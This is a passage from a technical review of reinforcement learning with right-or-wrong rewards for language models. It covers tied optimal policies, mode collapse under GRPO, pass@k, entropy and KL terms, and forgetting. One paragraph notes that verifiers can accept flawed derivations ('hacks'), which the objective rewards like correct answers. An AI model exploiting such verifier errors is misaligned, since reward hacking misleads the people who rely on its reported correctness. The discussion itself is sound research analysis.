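| Uniform-correct policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Any mixture of best policies is also a best policy. For example, tossing a coin to choose between the single-answer policy and the filtered model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.22, 0.18, 0 and 0, and J is still 1.

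The filtered model is the base model with the incorrect answers removed and the proportions among the correct ones kept. Sampling from it requires no training: one draws answers from the base model until the verifier accepts one, which takes two draws on average in this example. Dymetman proves that it is the closest to the base model of all the policies with J = 1. For any such policy π,

KL(π, base) = KL(π, filtered) + log(1 / J of the base model)

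The last term is the same for every π (log 2 ≈ 0.69 in the example), so the total is smallest when π is the filtered model. The total is 0.05 higher for the uniform-correct policy and 1.61 higher for the single-answer policy.

The uniform-correct policy gives every correct answer the same probability and incorrect answers none. Lochab and colleagues argue for it because it is robust. If conditions change after training and the correct answer a policy gives most often stops working, the success probability falls to 0 for the single-answer policy, 0.56 for the filtered model and 0.67 for the uniform-correct policy. Lochab and colleagues prove that the uniform-correct policy has the highest worst-case success probability however many correct answers stop working, as long as at least one still works.

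Whether a uniform division of probability is desirable depends on what counts as one answer. If each complete text counts separately, a method that a model can write up in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the probability of a method it can write up in only one way. Lochab and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by treating all texts that use the same strategy as one answer, but an ordinary verifier does not identify which strategy a text uses.

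The correct set may also contain answers that nobody wants, such as flawed derivations that end in the right number. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls incorrect responses that the verifier accepts "hacks" and notes that the objective does not distinguish them from correct ones. If answer 3 in the example were a hack, the filtered model would double its probability from 0.18 to 0.36, and the uniform-correct policy would raise it to 0.33. The single-answer policy would drop it, so concentration within the correct set is sometimes an improvement. All three policies would still have J = 1.

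### Other algorithms, same tie

Training algorithms differ in how they weight correct and incorrect answers, but this does not remove the tie. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods maximise an increasing function h of the success probability, averaged over prompts. For REINFORCE, h(J) is J itself. For rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers and discards the rest, it is close to log J. For GRPO with large groups it is close to 2 arcsin √J. With small groups the formula is messier but still depends only on J. (This analysis leaves out GRPO's clipping.)

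An increasing function of J is largest where J is largest, so all three methods have the same best policies. Even the direction of the expected update on a single problem is the same, because the gradient of h(J) is the gradient of J multiplied by the slope of h. The slopes determine how much each problem counts:

| Method | Function of J | Slope at J = 0.1 | Slope at J = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | J | 1 | 1 |
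| Rejection sampling | log J | 10 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √J | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Rejection sampling thus gives far more weight to problems the model seldom solves. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to J itself. They add that if the model is flexible enough to reach J = 1 on every problem, the choice of function does not change the optimum. The choice can still affect how training reaches the optimum.

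### Small terms that break the tie

The policies tie because several answers share the highest reward. If the three correct answers had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, only the single-answer policy would have an expected reward of 1, while the filtered model would have 0.88. Unlike with a right-or-wrong reward, maximizing expected reward would then require a loss of variety.

Adding a small term to the reward can reduce the infinitely many best policies to one. Suppose the three correct answers are 200, 300 and 400 tokens long, and the trainer subtracts 0.0001 from the reward for each token. Their rewards become 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, so the only best policy is to always give answer 1, even though the base model gives it least often of the three. A penalty ten times smaller would lead to the same best policy.

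In GRPO, even the size of the update can be independent of the size of the penalty. In a group of eight correct rollouts, four with answer 1 and four with answer 2, all advantages are zero under the plain reward. With the penalty, the mean reward is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four rollouts had been correct and four incorrect. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a reward difference of 0.01 into a full-sized update. The smaller penalty would also give advantages of +1 and −1, provided that any constant added to the denominator is much smaller than the standard deviation.

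Length penalties are common because long answers take more compute to generate. *Think in Blocks* (2025) divides a model's reasoning into blocks and combines a right-or-wrong reward with penalties on the number and length of the blocks. The penalties are weighted more heavily as accuracy rises, so length has the most influence on problems where correctness no longer distinguishes the answers.

An entropy bonus breaks the tie in the opposite direction by adding τ times the policy's entropy to the objective, where τ is a small weight. The optimum then gives all correct answers equal probability and each incorrect answer e^(−1/τ) times that probability. With τ = 0.1 in the five-answer example, an incorrect answer is about 1/22,000 as likely as a correct one. Lochab and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that the uniform-correct policy is the only optimum for small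 enough τ. In their proof, they assume that moving a little probability to an unused answer adds at most a fixed amount of entropy per unit moved, but the gain per unit grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero.

The difference is negligible with two incorrect answers, but a language model can write far more incorrect texts than correct ones, and their tiny probabilities could add up. Lochab and colleagues warn that an entropy bonus over all answers can shift probability to incorrect ones. The KL penalty also breaks the tie, and its ideal optimum approaches the filtered model as the penalty's weight goes to zero.

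### Approaching a maximum that the policy never reaches

A language model computes its token probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so every incorrect text keeps some probability and J stays below 1 however long training lasts. Policies with different shares still tie at every lower value of J. In the five-answer example, the policies (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.196, 0.431, 0.353, 0.01, 0.01) both have J = 0.98. The second divides probability among the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model. Both can approach J = 1 without becoming more alike. A run's final policy depends on its starting point, its update rule and the answers it happens to sample.

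Dymetman found that the result can depend on the training path in this way even when the objective has a single best policy. The task was to write three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, with the first equal to the last. The model could represent the filtered model exactly, and a KL penalty with a small weight made the single best policy close to that filtered model. Exact gradient ascent from the base model nevertheless ended near a policy that almost always wrote the same sequence. The collapse was much weaker when training started from a solution found with a larger penalty weight. Without a penalty, optimisation has succeeded once J is near 1, even if the policy has collapsed, because no policy can score much higher.

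A right-or-wrong reward neither favours collapse nor resists it. d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that once J = 1, every division among correct answers earns the same expected reward, so the concentration must come from the dynamics of training. Collapsed policies are also unusual among the best policies. If someone picked one of the best policies in the five-answer example at random, with all divisions equally likely, the chance that a single answer had more than 95 percent of the probability would be 0.75 percent. Training does not pick at random, so its chance of collapse may be different.

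### Why concentration cannot lower pass@k on the same problem

On a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − J)^k, which depends on the success probability J but not on how that probability is divided among the correct answers. Lochab and colleagues describe pass@64 as a measure of coverage over distinct correct solutions, but it does not measure that on any one problem. A method that raises average pass@64 must have raised the success probability on some problems, most likely hard ones. Lochab and colleagues also measure the variety of solutions separately, by comparing the equations in correct answers.

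For the same reason, training directly on pass@k does not break the tie. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, write out the gradient of pass@k for a single problem, which is

k(1 − J)^(k−1) × ∇J

The gradient of pass@k is the ordinary gradient of J multiplied by a nonnegative factor. For k = 8, this factor is 5.6 on a problem with J = 0.05 and 0.06 on one with J = 0.5. Training on pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, but it treats all correct answers to a problem alike.

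Pass@k and pass@1 can still conflict when training covers many problems. Barakat and colleagues say that two problems interfere negatively if a small update that raises the success probability on one tends to lower it on the other. Interference can arise because the same parameters produce the answers to both. If the hard problems that pass@k emphasises interfere negatively with many others, training on pass@k can lower average pass@1. Ordinary RLVR can in turn lower pass@k by gaining accuracy on some problems while losing it on others.

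### How a lost method lowers coverage on other problems

RLVR can reduce coverage only when problems share something, such as a method of solution. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that if every problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient, J would never fall on any problem, and pass@k would never drop below the base model's at any k. With small groups of rollouts, chance can still lower J temporarily.

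In a hypothetical example, two methods, A and B, both work on every training problem, but half of the test problems need A and the other half need B. The base model picks each method half the time, regardless of which one the problem needs, and succeeds on 40 percent of tries when the method fits. It therefore solves each training problem on 40 percent of tries and each test problem on 20 percent.

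Now suppose training improves the model's execution, so that it succeeds on 90 percent of tries when the method fits. The trained model might use only A, or it might still use A and B equally often. Both versions have J = 0.9 on every training problem, so the reward cannot distinguish them. Their results on the test problems are as follows.

| Tries per problem (k) | Base model | Trained, only A | Trained, A and B |
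|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 36% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 49% | 50% | 83% |
| 4 | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| 16 | 97% | 50% | 100% |

With one try, the two trained models also score the same on the test problems, 45 percent. The model that uses only A solves 90 percent of the half where A works and none of the other half, while the other model solves 45 percent of each half. With more tries, the first model cannot get past 50 percent, and the base model overtakes it at k = 4. Losing B lowered coverage only on problems that only B could solve, and the training set had none of these.

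The example assumes that no other method can replace B, and that a model that loses B on the training problems also loses it on the test problems. A model that recognised which problems need B might still use it on those problems.

Liu turns the second assumption into a theorem. In Liu's model, a policy is a fixed mix of strategies that it uses on all problems, and each strategy solves each problem with a fixed probability. If every strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems, any change in the mix that raises pass@1 must lower the success probability somewhere. It is not enough for each strategy to be the best on some problem. One of Liu's examples has three strategies with these success probabilities:

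| Problem | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each strategy is the best on one problem. Yet a policy that uses strategy 1 on 60 percent of tries and strategy 2 on the other 40 percent can switch entirely to strategy 3 without doing worse on any problem. Its success probabilities go from 0.96, 0.94 and 0.50 to 0.96, 0.96 and 1. Using only strategy 3 is harmless here because it is nearly as good as strategies 1 and 2 on the problems where they are best.

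Even if training lowers the success probability on some problem, the base model may never overtake the trained one in average pass@k. At very large k, this average depends mainly on the problems with the lowest success probabilities. Liu proves that the base model must eventually overtake if only strategies with below-average success can solve its hardest problems, because training moves probability away from those strategies. If success drops on easier problems instead, the trained model can stay ahead at every k.

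The paper's subtitle, that every pass@1 gain lowers pass@k, is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. In Liu's model, training can change how often a policy uses a strategy, but not how well it executes it. In the two-method example, the model that kept both methods more than doubled its pass@1 and beat the base model at every k, because it executed both methods better. Liu's model also doesn't explain why B would disappear. Its update multiplies each strategy's weight by a factor that depends on the strategy's average success, so two methods that work equally well keep their proportions.

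### Evidence that the loss spreads between problems

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, looked for this kind of spread during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on sets of 7,500 and 3,840 mathematics problems. After each pass through the data, they counted the training problems the model had solved at least once so far and compared this with the number the base model solved in the same total number of tries.

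If training on one problem did not affect the others, the trained model should never have solved fewer problems than the base model. Until it solves a problem, every group of rollouts on that problem is entirely incorrect and gives no reward gradient, so it would keep answering as the base model does. In practice, the trained model solved problems faster at first but ended up solving fewer than the base model. It also produced fewer different final answers on the problems it had not solved. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity on solved problems had spread to unsolved ones. The answers they counted on unsolved problems were all wrong, so the count measures the variety of guesses rather than methods, but fewer different guesses still mean fewer chances of finding the right answer.

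Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, used Countdown puzzles to create a setup close to the two-method example. A solver can search depth-first, following one line of calculation as far as it goes, or breadth-first, comparing many partial calculations at each step. With a limited search budget and rules for discarding unpromising branches, only one of the two methods can solve some puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B to 7B parameters on written-out searches of both kinds. They also built a test set of puzzles on which one kind of search succeeded less than 5 percent of the time and the other did better.

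On many puzzles, the models used one kind of search for almost all their tries, and balancing the training data reduced this only somewhat. The group then trained a separate model for each kind of search and gave each model half the tries. Pass@1 stayed the same or fell slightly, but pass@1,024 rose by up to 8 percent on ordinary puzzles and up to 20 percent on the special test set. In the two-method example, splitting the tries evenly would raise pass@4 from 91 to 99 percent for the model that kept both methods, since two of the four tries would be certain to use the right one. All of this training was supervised, so the Countdown result shows how much underusing a method can lower pass@k when k is large, but not that RLVR causes the underuse.

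Keeping a second method helps little if the model cannot carry it out. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) gave three models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, plans for different approaches to mathematics problems. With the same number of tries, covering more approaches led to better results. But fine-tuning a model to look for several approaches improved accuracy mainly on problems where the model could already reach a solution by each of them. If the base model in the two-method example had never succeeded with B, it would have lost nothing by dropping B.

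## The view that the update rule concentrates probability on one answer

A right-or-wrong reward ranks all fully correct policies equally, so something else must make trained models favour one answer. Lochab and colleagues attribute this to the policy-gradient update, as do Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that an answer's update is proportional to the probability the answer already has, so the more likely of two correct answers pulls further ahead even though both earn a reward of 1. Lochab and colleagues add that sampling noise can start this process even when the answers are equally likely at first. Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable as long as training maximises expected reward.

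### Why the likelier answer pulls ahead

The derivation uses a simplified policy that has one adjustable number, a logit z, for each complete answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_k)

Differentiating the success probability J with respect to a logit gives

∂J/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − J)

where r_i is the verifier's mark. This equals p_i(1 − J) for a correct answer and −p_i J for an incorrect one. Under exact gradient ascent, each logit moves at a rate equal to its derivative. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits, so for two correct answers

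d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − J)

The right-hand side is positive whenever answer 1 is more likely than answer 2 and the policy still makes some mistakes. Both answers have the same advantage, 1 − J. They differ only in the factor p_i, because the policy produces the more likely answer more often and so reinforces it more often.

At the start of Dymetman's five-answer example, the logit of answer 2 rises at a rate of 0.22 × 0.50 = 0.11 and the logit of answer 1 rises at 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, so the log of the ratio of answer 2's probability to answer 1's grows at 0.06. If both logits rose at the same rate, this ratio would stay constant.

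Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove the same result in a different way for a policy that mixes fixed strategies. They replace each logit z by v = e^(−z) and show that if two strategies share the highest reward, the difference v₂ − v₁ stays constant while v₁ and v₂ shrink. The ratio of the strategies' probabilities, p₁/p₂, equals v₂/v₁, which is 1 plus that constant divided by v₁, so an initial lead keeps growing.

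Because of the factor p_i, a rare answer also has little influence on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that giving the wrong reward to an initially improbable output barely changes the result of policy-gradient training. Training would therefore produce almost the same policy whether the verifier accepted a very rare correct derivation or mistakenly rejected it.

### The same effect in groups of rollouts

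GRPO estimates the gradient from a small group of rollouts. Lochab and colleagues describe what follows as a cycle of four steps:

1. Likelier answers appear more often. Among K rollouts, an answer with probability p appears K × p times on average. With 8 rollouts in the five-answer example, that is 1.76 times for answer 2 and 0.8 times for answer 1.
2. Every correct rollout has the same advantage A⁺, so an answer's total update is its count times A⁺.
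3. The likelier answer gains on the other, which makes the counts in the next group more unequal.
4. An answer whose probability falls well below 1/K seldom appears at all, and then has no rollouts of its own to raise its probability.

For a learning rate η, they give the expected change in the log-ratio per update as

η A⁺ K (p₁ − p₂)

This agrees with the exact-gradient result. In a large group, A⁺ is √((1 − J)/J), which is 1 − J divided by √(J(1 − J)). *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) gives the same factor, [J(1 − J)]^(−1/2), as the weight GRPO puts on a problem. This factor multiplies the updates of all answers to the problem equally, so it changes how fast the policy moves but not the path it takes. With large groups and small steps, GRPO and plain gradient ascent therefore reach the same shares at any given success probability.

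The fourth step depends on the chance that an answer with probability p appears in a group of K rollouts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With 8 rollouts, an answer with probability 1 percent appears in 7.7 percent of groups, and an answer with probability 0.1 percent appears in 0.8 percent. With 64 rollouts, the 1 percent answer appears in 47 percent of groups.

Lochab and colleagues say that an answer missing from the group loses probability and that the collapse becomes irreversible, but neither is always true. A missing correct answer does become less likely relative to every correct answer in the group, because their logits rise and its own stays the same. Its own probability can still rise, however. Suppose a problem has correct answers A and B with probabilities of 10 and 1 percent and an incorrect answer C with 89 percent, and a group contains one A and seven Cs. The update takes so much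 probability from C that B gains some too, although proportionally less than A. A rare answer can also recover if it is sampled, since it then gets the same advantage as any other correct rollout, but this becomes unlikely, and the average drift works against recovery.

### How far the shares move in the five-answer example

The equations also show how much concentration to expect at a given level of accuracy. Let c_i be the shares among correct answers, so that p_i = J c_i. Each correct logit then rises at the rate J c_i (1 − J). J rises at a rate equal to the sum of its squared derivatives, which works out to J²(1 − J)²(0.5 + Σc²). The 0.5 comes from the two equally likely incorrect answers. Measuring progress by L = −ln(1 − J), which increases by 2.3 each time the failure probability falls tenfold, removes time from the equations:

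dz_i/dL = c_i / (J (0.5 + Σc²))

Solving this from the base model's shares gives the middle column below. The last column starts from the same correct answers but spreads the incorrect half of the probability thinly over very many answers, which is closer to a language model's distribution. The 0.5 then drops to almost zero.

| Success probability | Shares of answers 1, 2, 3 (two incorrect answers) | Shares of answers 1, 2, 3 (very many incorrect answers) |
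|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0, 44.0, 36.0 | 20.0, 44.0, 36.0 |
| 90% | 11.2, 56.5, 32.3 | 3.9, 78.9, 17.2 |
| 99% | 3.9, 78.9, 17.2 | 0.4, 97.7, 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.0, 93.9, 5.1 | 0.04, 99.8, 0.2 |

With two incorrect answers, probability concentrates moderately as success rises to 90 percent. PCMD, the chance that two correct answers differ, falls from 0.64 to 0.56. Answer 1 loses almost half its share of the total probability of correct answers, but that total nearly doubles, so answer 1's own probability is still about 10 percent, as at the start. At 99 percent success, its probability has fallen to about 4 percent and PCMD to 0.35.

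With very many incorrect answers, the most likely correct answer already has a 79 percent share when the policy reaches 90 percent success. If there are two likely incorrect answers, lowering their logits produces much of the increase in J, so the correct logits need not rise far. When the failures are spread over thousands of answers, each too rare to receive much of an update, almost all the improvement has to come from raising correct logits, and the logit of the most likely correct answer rises fastest. The amount of collapse at a given accuracy therefore depends on how probability is spread over the incorrect answers as well as the correct ones.

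### Controlled experiments

Lochab and colleagues tested the cycle on a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and one logit per output. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty, starting from three different splits of probability among the correct outputs, and ran each case with five random seeds.

| Starting shares | Which output won | Entropy among correct outputs at the end |
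|---|---|---|
| 57, 29, 14 | The initial leader, in all five runs | 16% of the maximum |
| 41, 32, 27 | The initial leader, in all five runs | 32% of the maximum |
| 33, 33, 33 | One output in three runs, each of the others in one | Not given as a single figure; one output dominated every run |

An entropy of 16 percent of the maximum corresponds to a leading share of about 96 percent, and an entropy of 32 percent corresponds to about 90 percent. Success stayed high throughout, so J alone would not have shown the change.

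The case that starts from equal shares matters most, because exact gradient ascent would keep those shares equal. Any finite group is likely to contain the three outputs in unequal numbers, and a group made up only of correct answers must do so if K isn't divisible by three. The update turns this chance imbalance into a small difference in probability, which the drift then enlarges. Variety can therefore disappear even if the base model gives the three outputs equal probability, although nobody could predict which one will remain.

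This experiment was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions. It confirms that the drift can overcome sampling noise within a few hundred steps, but a language model, unlike the model in this experiment, has no separate logit for each answer.

Sinha and colleagues used small grid worlds, in which the policy takes several steps before it reaches an outcome. In one, two outcomes had the same reward, but 35 paths led to outcome A and only 7 to outcome B. The policy trained with GRPO reached both outcomes early in training, but later reached A nearly 100 percent of the time, even with an entropy bonus. If all paths are equally likely at first, A is five times as likely as B. A model could similarly come to favor a solution method that it can write up in many ways.

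Another of their tests used a grid with several equally good regions arranged symmetrically. GRPO again concentrated on one of them. So did FlowRL, which is designed to match the distribution of rewards instead of maximising the expected reward, and it ended up as far from the target distribution as GRPO. Changing the objective in this way did not help, which casts doubt on the claim that expected reward is the cause. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. This spread the policy over all the regions, which supports the view that the probability factor contributes to the collapse.

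They also trained a language model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on puzzles with several valid hypotheses and a right-or-wrong reward. After GRPO, repeated sampling recovered 16 percent of the valid hypotheses in a task on causal graphs, 32 percent in one on three-dimensional block structures and 9.5 percent in one on Boolean expressions. Their modified GRPO recovered 44, 90 and 61 percent on the same tasks. The comparison does not include the model before training, so it shows that the model misses many valid hypotheses after GRPO, but not how many of those it could find before.

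An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows how such a choice can hurt performance on other problems. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to imitate three characters, in proportions of 80, 15 and 5 percent. The first answered only questions labelled 2024, the second answered questions labelled up to 2025, and the third answered questions labelled up to 2026. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 rewards the second and third characters equally. The trained model did well on those questions but poorly on questions labelled 2026, which only the third character could answer. It would also have done poorly on the 2026 questions if the two characters had kept their initial three-to-one ratio, so this result does not by itself demonstrate the drift.

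### Is the collapse inevitable?

The drift contains the factor 1 − J, so it fades as the policy approaches perfect accuracy. Lochab and colleagues treat A⁺ as a constant when they say that the drift keeps accelerating as the gap between two answers widens, but A⁺ shrinks as J rises. In the five-answer example with two incorrect answers, the GRPO drift between answers 2 and 1, (p₂ − p₁)√((1 − J)/J), is 0.12 at the start, 0.14 at 90 percent success and 0.07 at 99 percent. Small groups weaken the drift further, because at 99 percent success, 92 percent of groups of 8 are entirely correct and produce no reward gradient.

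Sinha and colleagues say that the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities grows exponentially, even when their rewards are equal. That would require the likelier outcome's advantage to stay well above zero, but a correct answer's advantage is 1 − J, which shrinks to zero as the success rate J approaches 1. The likelier correct answer therefore pulls ahead only while the policy still fails sometimes. Under plain gradient ascent in the example, reaching 99 percent success takes about seven times as long as reaching 90 percent, and over that stretch the ratio of answer 2 to answer 1 rises only from 5 to 20. If every outcome had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the exact gradient would not change the policy.

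A real result nevertheless supports the word "inevitable". Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leading option eventually takes all the probability or the others keep some. For a policy with one logit per option, the leader's share approaches 100 percent unless two options are exactly tied for the lead. Exact gradient ascent never changes the sum of the logits, because the derivatives p_i(r_i − J) add up to zero. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the logits of inferior options fall without limit, so the logit of at least one of the best options must rise without limit, which sends its v to zero. The differences between the v's of the best options stay constant, so only the initial leader's v can go to zero. But this result describes infinite training, and the shares when a run stops may be far from that limit.

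The limit also depends on the algorithm. Sinha and colleagues write that the collapse is independent of the "exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm", but their theorem assumes softmax logits, plain gradient ascent and a pure expected-reward objective. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient ascent, which rescales each step using the policy's probabilities, maximises the same objective but keeps the ratios between equally rewarded options fixed.

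The theorem does not cover an entropy bonus either, because the bonus changes the objective. Its push towards equal shares does not fade as J approaches 1. In the table with two incorrect answers, a bonus with a weight of 0.10 would be enough to stop answer 2 from gaining on answer 1 at the 90 percent point, and 0.017 would be enough at the 99 percent point. GRPO collapsed despite an entropy bonus in the grid worlds of Sinha and colleagues. In the 20-output experiment of Lochab and colleagues, the bonus kept the correct outputs balanced but led to more incorrect ones. Whether collapse occurs probably depends on the strength of the bonus, and may also depend on the structure of the task.

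Lochab and colleagues also compare GRPO to a Pólya urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The comparison explains why early luck matters, but the classical urn settles at a random split rather than on a single colour. If it starts with one ball of each of three colours, all final splits are equally likely, so one colour rarely ends up with almost all the balls. A colour with twice the share gains twice as many balls on average, so its expected share stays the same. Under the softmax update, an answer with twice the probability has a logit that rises twice as fast, so its probability gains about four times as much before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This stronger reinforcement concentrates probability on one answer.

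### From single answers to methods of solution

Different problems share parameters in a language model, so training on one problem can affect the model's answers to others. Lochab and colleagues made two passes through 10,000 problems with 8 rollouts per problem each time, so the model attempted each problem only 16 times. Two updates are far too few for the cycle to concentrate probability on one answer to a single problem. If the cycle causes the concentration seen in real models, it must act mainly on methods that many problems have in common.

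Each of their batches contained 64 problems with 8 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in total. A method that the model uses 1 percent of the time on every problem would appear in 7.7 percent of the groups but in 99.4 percent of the batches. So a shared method should survive at much lower probabilities than the single-group calculation suggests, provided that some of its successes fall in groups that also contain failures.

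Methods also differ from single answers in that they don't all have the same expected reward, since an attempt at a sound method can still go wrong. The analysis of Lochab and colleagues leaves this out, but the general theorem of Sinha and colleagues covers it, because it allows any rewards:

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Here a is a method's average reward minus J. Suppose a model uses three methods on 60, 10 and 30 percent of tries, and they succeed 80, 95 and 20 percent of the time. The average reward J is 0.635. The most common method's logit rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.165 = 0.099 and the most reliable method's at 0.1 × 0.315 = 0.032, so the common method's lead over the better one grows at first. With exact gradients, the better method must win in the end, but in a real run it might become too rare to be sampled long before then. Favoring a common method over a better one, even for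 a while, is a more serious failure than choosing arbitrarily between equally good methods. But when a trained model drops a method, it may be because the method worked less often.

Evidence from trained language models is consistent with the theory but does not isolate the effect it describes. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) followed rare correct answers through training. They sampled 800 answers per problem from the base model, kept 97 training problems with at least 100 different correct answers, and selected the five least likely correct answers to each. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that gives less weight to problems the model already solves most of the time. With 8 rollouts, the rare answers had more total probability under the modified version on 89 of the 97 problems, and a larger share of the probability assigned to all sampled correct answers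 on 77.

The drift would produce this pattern, since a problem that receives smaller updates moves less far along the path in the table. But both models had been trained, so the comparison does not show how much either lost relative to the base model. The least likely texts may also be unusual wordings of common methods. In the OLMo-3 models that Zhou and Li measured, RLVR raised accuracy while leaving the variety of calculations almost unchanged. That result is compatible with a tendency to favour the likelier answer, but it contradicts the claim that collapse is inevitable within an ordinary training run.

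## The view that on-policy training stays close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends towards the policy closest to the base model in KL divergence among all those that solve the task. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if each update favours the likelier correct answer, since such updates should pull the policy away from the base model's proportions. They attribute the tendency to on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just produced. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains a model to imitate answers from another source, which may be far from anything the model would write. If they are right, RLVR should end near the filtered model, which has the smallest KL(policy, base) of all policies with J = 1.

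### Condition on correctness, then refit

Their theorem for right-or-wrong rewards describes training as a repetition of two steps:

1. Condition on correctness. Remove the incorrect answers from the current policy and rescale the rest. The result is the closest distribution to the current policy that contains only correct answers.
2. Refit the model. Choose the parameters that minimise KL(target, policy), where the target is the distribution from step 1. Supervised training on a large sample of the policy's own correct answers would do this.

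Shenfeld and colleagues state that the process converges to the policy with the smallest KL(policy, base) among the fully correct policies the model can represent. They assume a finite set of answers and an exponential family of policies (roughly, policies whose logits are linear in the parameters) in which every answer has positive probability. They also assume that the family contains a fully correct policy, and that either each refit is exact or the errors add up to a finite total. As they acknowledge, neural networks generally do not form such a family, so real training may not converge to this policy.

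An unrestricted policy reaches the filtered model in one round. In the five-answer example, conditioning turns (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25) into (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). The policy can match this target exactly, and a second round changes nothing.

The theorem's assumptions need some changes, however. If every answer has positive probability, no policy is fully correct, so the theorem must also allow limits of policies in the family. Assuming a finite total error is not enough either. Suppose the first refit in the example produces the uniform-correct policy, an error of about 0.05. All later rounds leave that policy unchanged and add no error, yet the final shares are a third each instead of 20, 44 and 36 percent. Each round takes its proportions from the previous policy, so later rounds never correct an early error.

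Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a policy-gradient step has the same direction as the first gradient step of a refit, but policy-gradient training does not complete the refit. A full refit would take many steps towards a fixed target, whereas policy-gradient training takes one step and then computes a new target from the policy it has just reached. With one logit per answer, the first step raises the three correct logits in the ratio 20 : 44 : 36, so answer 2 gains probability relative to the other two. Later steps towards a fixed target would reverse this gain, but policy-gradient training includes it in the next target. The theorem therefore does not rule out the drift towards the more likely answer.

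### Forgetting in language models and a small network

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much a model forgets when it learns a new task, defining forgetting as the loss of accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, comparing SFT with GRPO that used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method. As performance on the new task improved, accuracy on the benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

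On the chemistry task, a version of REINFORCE that learns only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that learns from both correct and incorrect answers behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore seems to come from on-policy sampling rather than from penalising wrong answers.

The ParityMNIST experiment studies the question in a setting where training can run to completion. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct labels for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and forgetting was its loss of accuracy on that task. A quadratic curve in KL(base, policy), measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, whichever method had trained the network. KL(policy, base), the quantity in the theorem, gave a slightly lower R² of 0.93. For the language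 models, the R² for KL(base, policy) was 0.71.

The most informative test compared reinforcement learning with SFT on labels drawn from an "oracle", which is the fully accurate labelling distribution closest to the base model for each image and amounts to the filtered model. The network trained on the oracle's labels retained more than the one trained by reinforcement learning. So although reinforcement learning came closer to the KL minimum than ordinary SFT did, it did not reach it.

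The comparison with ordinary SFT is also a lenient test of whether on-policy training preserves variety. One of the SFT datasets labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, so fitting it required a collapsed policy. The base network had learned from labels drawn at random from those with the right parity, so its correct labels began with roughly equal probabilities, where the drift towards the likelier answer is weakest.

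### A rival explanation for the reduced forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8B parameters. For example, when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, SFT on a larger model's answers gained 25.5 points of Countdown accuracy but lost 36.4 points on other tasks, while GRPO gained 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons. They too attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, but they explain its effect by the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises.

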